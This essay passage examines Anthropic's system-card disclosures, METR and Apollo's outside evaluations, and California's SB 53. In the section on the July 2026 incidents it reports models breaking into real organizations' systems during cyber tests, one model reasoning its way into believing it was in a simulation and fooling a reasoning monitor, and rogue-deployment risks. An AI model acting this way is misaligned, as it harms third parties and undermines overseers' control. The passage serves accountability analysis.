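The Opus 4.8 card has a similar example. When attackers had 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer, they succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic disclosed this decline in robustness and pointed to its safeguards as the remedy, but the 57% rate was measured with those safeguards already on.

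Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or proprietary methods, and others on very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. When the analysis came out, customers could not rerun even the simpler tests, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide.

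The researchers also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. However, Anthropic had stopped providing some details about contamination. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem was common to the leading companies. This makes Anthropic look better next to its rivals, but it also supports the objection, which implies that any company writing its own report would frame its results favorably. Anthropic does not appear to have replied.

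### The July 2026 incidents

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are the clearest evidence of how it interprets its own results. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23, and by July 24 it had found three break-ins at real organizations. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. On the day Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, Lori Trahan, a member of Congress sponsoring a frontier AI bill, wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system".

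Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model during a test. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic also disclosed awkward details about Mythos 5, which had reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

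On August 10, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from both companies, according to his office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic replied on August 24 with the letter on Calvin's list, in which it blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

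One week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic changed its emphasis and blamed both a failure of operational security and the two alignment problems that its earlier cards had described in milder form. It published its full analysis on September 9. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. This changed the company's view of the two more advanced models in particular.

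| Model | Anthropic's account on July 30 | Anthropic's account on September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Realized that its target was real and continued, in some runs deciding that the target must be part of the exercise | Acted recklessly by almost never questioning that assumption, but attacked much less often when given clues that it had no permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Believed that it was in a simulation | Kept attacking despite clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
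| Internal research model | Stopped when it realized that its target was real, which fitted the idea that newer models behave better | May have stopped by luck, since it continued attacking in most of the reruns |

The July account of the research model is a good example of a lenient interpretation. Anthropic listed one case of a model stopping among its reasons for "cautious optimism", even though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled experiment. The reruns later undermined that reason.

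The letter to Congress is more troubling, though its key sentence is defensible if read literally. Even in September, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. But a member of Congress would probably have taken the sentence to mean that the models had behaved acceptably and the setup was to blame, which was not what Anthropic's researchers believed a week later. Ethan Perez of Anthropic publicly called the letter a mistake and said it did not reflect the company's best understanding.

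Casar (2026) told Amodei that the response was "insufficient". Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results, and it had not released the logs. It had also assured Congress that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attacks. Casar said that without the logs, this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

Anthropic tested that assurance itself, and it mostly held up. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in Anthropic's coding products would have blocked two. New automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The danger of using one AI system to examine another is that the examiner can accept the same bad argument.

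Casar had also complained that Anthropic would not say whether these three incidents were the only ones. A week after his letter, the company disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In a March review, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the released model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could not consider the January break-in, which happened in a test rather than in public use, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

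Anthropic's analysis of its training process shows how judgment can slip under pressure. By spring 2026, the company was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some exercises that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the exercises then in use, and said it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

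Anthropic's revision of its July account counts in its favor, since it came in less than six weeks and was worse for the company. Anthropic did the research behind the revision, but outsiders played a large part in the discovery of the incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted the first search, and the preparations for METR turned up the fourth case. Anthropic later raised its official rating of the risk from misalignment and cited the incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain.

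## Whether disclosure can replace independent verification

No reader could have found the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 by studying its cards more carefully.

Someone reading a system card may want to know whether the results are true, whether Anthropic left out anything important, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. A candid card largely lets readers check the conclusion, because they can redo the reasoning from the printed numbers. For example, they can see that Sonnet 4's virology scores did not meet the threshold for ruling the model out. But even when a company reports honestly and completely, readers can't confirm from the card alone that the numbers are accurate or that nothing important is missing.

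### Outside testing in the Opus 4 card

Anthropic did include some outsiders' work in the Opus 4 card. Apollo Research advised against deploying the deceptive early snapshot it had tested, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice and explained why it thought the released model was different. The snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic had since worked on. Based on its own similar tests and a brief check of Apollo's samples, Anthropic was reasonably confident that the final model had the problem to a much smaller degree.

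Anthropic published outside evaluator Apollo's recommendation against releasing a version of its model, which few companies would do. However, Anthropic itself supplied the reason for setting that warning aside. Apollo could have repeated its tests on the final model, but the system card doesn't report that it did.

The US and UK governments' AI institutes also tested Opus 4. The card describes the tests in one short section and includes none of the results. Readers learn that the tests took place and that Anthropic released the model afterwards, but they can't tell whether the institutes found nothing or found something worrying that Anthropic believed it had fixed.

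### What METR found by asking

Later in 2025, METR got much more access when it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, were very unlikely to commit sabotage that led to a catastrophe. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, saw sample data from the alignment tests in the Claude 4 card, and got permission to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot.

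METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. A model penalized for this may learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

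Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about its own training process when it gave its first answer, and nothing suggests that it was dishonest. A company can't disclose a fact it has wrong. This is probably the best argument for outside checks, because it applies even to a company with perfect intentions.

For its review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to test whether their accounts matched, but it managed only one such interview. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It judged the redactions in the public report reasonable. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information and changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning that never showed up in its written thoughts.

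In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and several months of public use suggested that the model could not automate research and development.

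Much of this criticism needed no special access. A careful reader could have objected to the survey's small size because Anthropic had described the survey. But to catch the miscounted answer, someone has to compare the summary with the responses.

### Access at Anthropic's discretion

According to METR's list of *Updates*, a METR employee also spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR then gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

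Outsiders without such arrangements have to test what customers can buy. In June 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5 undermine outside evaluations. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, but a hidden limit stops it from completing 20 of those. An outside tester will report a score of 40% and may conclude that the model is less capable than it is. A tester who knew about the limit could use the same score as evidence about the product, though not about the underlying model. Disclosure of restrictions therefore matters even to people who plan to check everything themselves.

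Even government testers may be unable to examine a model unless the company agrees. In September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. People in the UK worried that Washington alone would review the most advanced systems. The institute had supplied some of the least flattering results in earlier cards, including the finding that Mythos 5 compromised safety research more often than older models. Those results don't show why Anthropic declined, and METR still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that month.

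### The October 2026 terms

By then, some evaluators wanted a different arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. A dangerous model might already have been in use inside the company for months, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can measure. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo had the opposite problem with Opus 4, which it tested so early that Anthropic could reply that the model had since changed. An evaluator who stays throughout development can follow up on both early and late results.

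Amodei had committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in September, and on October 15 the company announced that it had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

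Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It therefore wanted evaluators to see that information and share their evidence and conclusions with everyone else. This amounts to an admission that publishing system cards is not enough, since the company will never publish everything a reader would need to check them.

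The terms give METR and Anthropic each some control over what the public sees. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them. But EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR insists on the right to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

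OpenAI announced its own version in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of four outside groups but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

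### One claim as a test

In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Outsiders had an unusually good chance to check this claim. The claim matters because a company whose models speed up the creation of better models could soon have systems that it doesn't know how to control.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to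 Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Their main measure, a composite of many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

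METR's estimate neither confirms nor refutes the card's claim, because Anthropic's claim was about acceleration due to AI, and METR was measuring acceleration from all causes. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. If the pace has tripled, AI alone has raised it to about 2.6 times the old rate. The card also came out before METR finished its work, and the word "sustained" allows for a recent doubling that might not last.

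Readers of the card would still have wanted to know how close the judgment was. Brinsa describes a similar gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement could be true and still give readers the wrong impression.

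METR also interpreted the evidence differently from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR's review is supposed to provide an outside check, but the public can't check METR either. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a method for improving models twice as fast would be valuable to any competitor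 and dangerous if it spread. But it also means that Anthropic may be least able to publish the most important evidence about this risk.

The House of Commons committee on business and science asked for more information. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), told the committee's chair that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report, even to Parliament. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess. A second evaluator or a confidential briefing for legislators might have reduced that trade-off, since neither would require publishing the details.

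People have still relied on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR's assessment had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Two organizations now vouch for the speedup instead of one, but how much the second adds depends on how independent it is.

### The dispute over METR's independence

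A month before Anthropic announced its October terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges was responding to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

METR supplies some of the evidence for the first charge. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of the models they sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation program to the grantmaker Coefficient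 Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

Anthropic's published criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard in the narrow sense. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so even if that included the RAND money, it was only about a seventh of the total. The free model use is harder to dismiss. METR says it uses the access and tokens that companies provide for its evaluations, research and engineering, and it would struggle to replace them if a company withdrew them. The social ties are harder to measure. During the November assessment, a METR team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

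METR's record suggests that these ties have not led it to approve Anthropic's claims automatically. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected the company on its own training, and told the public how much of its evidence was missing. But in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR always agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk in question was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, or because its reviewers share Anthropic's assumptions. A few evaluators from outside this social circle would help show which explanation is right.

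The difference in size is a more practical problem. METR has about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. That was enough to study a single question closely, but six people can't follow everything that happens at Anthropic and will have to choose what to examine.

Gyges ranks evaluators' lack of authority last among the objections, but it may be the most serious. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bank can't cancel part of an inspection. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.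 Even an honest, well-funded evaluator can therefore have a reason to hold back criticism.

The October terms partly answer this. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, so METR can embarrass it, and people would notice if the company ended the arrangement after a critical report. But the November work began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, so it is an imperfect test of them. The announcement also doesn't give METR the power to demand a document or delay a release. Gyges wanted at least a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

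### What California requires

Anthropic's disclosures are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 is close to the law Anthropic proposed in July 2025, and a system card can serve as the required report.

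The law also makes developers report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It protects whistleblowers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the incident rules are narrow and focus on events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the break-ins of 2026 probably fell outside them.

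Nobody has to check the reports. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to let them verify its results, and the state doesn't have to test the model. Companies may redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could use that version to investigate, but only after someone suspected a lie. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits by independent firms, but Newsom vetoed it.
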